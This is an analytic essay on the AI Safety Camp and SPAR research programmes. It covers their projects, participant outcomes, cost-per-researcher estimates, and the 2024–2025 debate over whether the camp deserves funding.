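Jeremy Gillen's team planned to study variations of the quantilizer, an algorithm that picks at random from the most promising options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. They hoped that an AI unsure of its goal would have reason to hold back in this way. The team instead spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples. It concluded that an AI with well-calibrated beliefs about its true goal should still maximise expected value, and that problems arise when the AI starts from the wrong assumptions. This undercuts the simplest version of the original idea, which probably explains why the team made little progress on new algorithms.

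One of its members, Benjamin Kolb, returned two years later, apparently as the lead of a tenth-edition project on the same subject. Kolb's team built practical versions of the quantilizer and tested them in two settings. In both, the quantilizers beat the usual method, which penalises a model for straying from a reference policy. The work on algorithms was therefore done, but at a second camp and by a mostly new team.

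Paul Bricman's project changed because its premise was weak. Just before the camp, he had tried to train a language model to reason better by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. The team asked whether winning a debate is a good measure of finding the truth, and found fundamental problems with the initial proposal. This was a useful result, though a reviewer who questioned his assumptions in the autumn might have found some of these problems sooner.

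Nicholas Kees Dupuis fell ill at the start of a project he led on using language models to extend human thinking, and later often had to prioritize other commitments. The eleven team members still produced software tools, experiments and several posts across six smaller projects, most of which had their own leaders. Work that divides this easily can continue when its lead is unavailable, but a single long experiment might not. However, GPT-4 wrote most of the team's summary, so its praise for the members' efforts deserves little weight.

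The most successful project of that edition kept its aim and grew. Koen Holtman recruited seven people to draft text for the safety standards that the EU's AI Act requires. Holtman and some outside collaborators were already active members of the European committee writing those standards, so the team had direct access to the people who would decide, which is the weakest step in many theories of change. By the end of the camp the team had drafted text on risk management for general-purpose AI and planned a second phase with new contributors. The project became an organisation, AI Standards Lab, and had received $594,000 in grants by early 2025. Ariel Gil, who joined as a team member and stayed on, guessed that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that the EU standards would be "a lot weaker".

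Project plans kept changing in the tenth edition. Leong proposed building wise AI advisers by training models to imitate people, but ended up arguing for research on wise advisers in general. A team recruited to evaluate the safety of language models in many languages instead wrote a survey of a technique for editing concepts inside a model. Another team, recruited to work on AI control, started with a smaller study of how to detect deception because control research needs a lot of experimental infrastructure. It submitted its first results to a workshop about six weeks into the camp, then used the remaining time to move towards AI control.

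At least 27 of that edition's 32 projects reported something at the end. The reports range from finished papers to a single sentence of intent, so we can't tell from them how many teams did what they had proposed. A strict count would also be unfair to a team that discovered a flaw in its premise. Charlie Steiner, who interviewed participants for an account of the camp in 2022, argued that a short, fixed schedule suits projects that resemble engineering and discourages the flailing around that conceptual work needs. The eighth edition fits his argument fairly well, since drafting standards is easier to split into pieces than research on the foundations of agency.

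### What participants did next

In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research published the most detailed study of AISC's participants, which AISC had commissioned. Sam Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection with the camp, but the firm's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni, and Yagudin co-wrote the assessment. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft. Holton named Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp, and AISC counts the firm itself among its successes, telling donors that it grew out of conversations there.

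Holton's team surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 replied, about a tenth of them. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the team also traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Leaving aside camp projects and their follow-ups, 21 of them first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. When Holton excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight remained, or 7.9% of the 101.

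From this, Arb Research estimated with 70% confidence that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. With 101 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 7.9% runs from about 4% to 15%. Applicants are already interested in the field, so some of the eight would have joined it without the camp, which makes the figure too high. The method also undercounts, because it misses anyone who went into campaigning or policy without publishing. People who would have joined anyway but started sooner because of the camp don't count as new researchers either. JJ Hepburn, an alumnus of the third edition, thinks the camp brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months.

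The cost estimate divides the camp's proposed yearly budget, $60,000 to $300,000, by the number of new researchers expected from 100 participants.

| Yearly budget | Cost per researcher if 5% convert | Cost per researcher if 10% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the low budget with the low conversion rate and the high budget with the high rate. Including the opposite pairings widens the range to $6,000 to $60,000. AISC has since operated near the bottom of its budget range, and its plan for the eleventh edition included $61,000 for two organisers. The cost would therefore be $6,000 to $12,000 if the conversion rate still held. For comparison, Arb Research calculated that a year's grant for someone learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000. The camp looks cheaper partly because its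 participants work for little or nothing. At about 140 hours each, 100 participants put in 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

None of the 101 people whose careers Holton's team traced came from an edition with project leads. The sixth edition, where mentors set the problems, was the closest to the present format. Some of the 24 survey replies may have come from the eighth edition, but the assessment doesn't separate them. The conversion rate is therefore evidence about AISC up to 2022. Even repeating the assessment with recent participants wouldn't isolate the effect of public proposals unless it compared those participants with similar people who had joined in another way.

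The evidence from later editions is less systematic. Several team members have gone on to lead projects. Sean Herrington, Ananthi Al Ramiah and Ihor Kendiukhov all joined teams in the tenth edition and led projects in the eleventh, and Kendiukhov also became a SPAR mentor. Marcel Mir wrote a thesis on the AI Act and then joined a ninth-edition project on disclosing training data. He appears to have led his own project the next year, and then took a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. These people may have been unusually committed from the start, but the camp at least gave them an opportunity to show their commitment.

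AI Safety Camp reports that alumni of roughly its first nine editions have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. The job count is an awkward measure of success even by the organisers' own standards, because it includes a position at OpenAI, and they consider such positions harmful on balance. Grants are a better measure. Projects that began at the camp have received about $1.4 million, of which 43% went to the standards project and 22% to work by Ellen and Anders Sandberg on whether advanced AI can be controlled. Projects from the two editions with project leads received $614,000 of the total, and all but $20,000 of that went to the standards project.

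### The dispute over AISC's value

The organisers ran the ninth edition without funding and said they would not run a tenth unless they got some. Their appeal for funding led to a long argument on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024.

One critic pointed out that only two of the papers on AISC's fundraising page dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. An alumnus replied that the page listed just eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Ellen said the camp had never aimed at publication and pointed to about 50 outputs, many of them forum posts. Linsefors thought most of the value came from what people learned. Two years earlier, Steiner had similarly attributed only about 15% of the camp's value to the research itself, compared with 35% to letting people test whether the work suits them and 30% to giving them something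 to show others. Ellen agreed with those weights for the first five editions.

The tenth edition is evidence against part of this criticism. Its teams produced a paper on how language models use punctuation, which they submitted to the AI conference AAAI, another on whether models plan ahead, and the survey on editing concepts. Two members of Abram Demski's team became co-authors of his paper on trust. The camp can evidently produce papers, but nobody has compared their quality across editions, and Arb Research deliberately avoided judging quality. The critic also argued that counting new researchers is not very informative because a few researchers do most of the valuable work, which the distribution of grants supports.

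Oliver Habryka's objection is the most directly relevant to public proposals. He had considered a grant to the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier editions. He recalled that the grant was for the 2023 edition. He was unexcited about almost all the project leads and their directions, thought the leads were much worse than in past years, and recommended against funding. He was unwilling to rely on the camp's earlier record because the new format depended so heavily on the leads.

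Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. AISC accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, and she expects people to disagree strongly about which ones are good. That explains why any single reader will dislike most of the list, but it doesn't answer Habryka's comparison with earlier years. An alumnus of the sixth edition who glanced through the ninth edition's projects found them no worse on average than the ones established mentors had proposed in his own year. Neither judgement was systematic; for that, several reviewers would have to rate old and new proposals without knowing which were which.

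If Habryka remembered the year correctly, AI Standards Lab came out of the edition he turned down. This suggests that a cheap camp can be worth funding even if most of its projects achieve little, provided the organisers don't reject the exceptional one. It doesn't refute Habryka, because he liked a small fraction of the projects and this may have been one of them. The organisers had listed being too unselective as a way the programme could fail, and they have since rejected a larger share of research proposals.

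Leong made a different case for stricter selection when the camp raised money again in early 2025. Linsefors defends the low bar partly by arguing that participants are adults who can judge projects for themselves. Leong thought Linsefors expected too much of newcomers, who learn what a strong theory of change looks like from the projects they join. Linsefors answered that AISC already requires projects to have a theory of change that makes sense. But a theory can make sense under some assumptions and still be a poor example to learn from, so this requirement doesn't answer Leong's objection. At least one participant in an earlier edition regretted joining and felt the time would have been better spent learning elsewhere.

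Critics also compared AISC with MATS, which relies on senior mentors, and argued that the best applicants would go to MATS. Linsefors agreed that AISC's participants are less talented on average, but said this was deliberate, because many people worth training can't get into MATS or can't take the time off. She thinks proposing and running one project is much easier than general mentoring, and that having a written plan and a lead who does some of the work makes up for inexperience. Tristan Williams, a former project lead, doubted that he had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR. Two members of his team have since switched their focus to AI safety, and at least one told him the project was a significant part of that decision.

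Stories like his fit Linsefors's argument, but some of the most enthusiastic endorsements come from people who took part under an earlier format. Lucius Bushnaq, now at Apollo Research, says the sixth edition got him into the field at least a year sooner, but that edition had established mentors. His experience is good evidence for AISC but weak evidence that less experienced leads can replace mentors.

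### What SPAR reports

SPAR makes stronger claims about its output, stating that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors, and that the conferences ICML and NeurIPS have accepted some of the work. The first claim is easy to meet because anyone can post a preprint, and SPAR gives no count for either. One mentee, Greta, received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the programme and thought the experience had helped.

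Most teams seem to get far enough to present something. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) advertised more than 90 projects from the fall 2025 round. Kairos counted 80 projects in that round, so the two figures must use different definitions, but neither is evidence that many teams gave up.

The closest thing to a recent evaluation is a 2026 review that Kairos called a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent searched for former participants who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each result. They found around 80 people at organisations that met a fairly high bar. That total covers all of Kairos's programmes, including its support for university groups, and Kairos didn't say how many came through SPAR. It also didn't give the total number of participants, which is needed to work out what share found such jobs. SPAR alone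 had 309 mentees in fall 2025. Kairos attributes a large fraction of the moves into AI safety mainly to its own efforts, because of surveys from before and after its programmes and because many of these people had been through no others. Unlike Holton, it published no estimate of how many would have made the move anyway.

SPAR doesn't strictly follow the senior-mentor model either. In spring 2023 it had about a dozen projects, each advised by an AI safety researcher. For later rounds, it suggested that graduate students and some MATS scholars would be good mentors if they had exciting ideas and were willing to guide undergraduates. The list of projects has since grown more than tenfold. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors, so it evidently doesn't expect a good proposal and a willing mentor to be enough.
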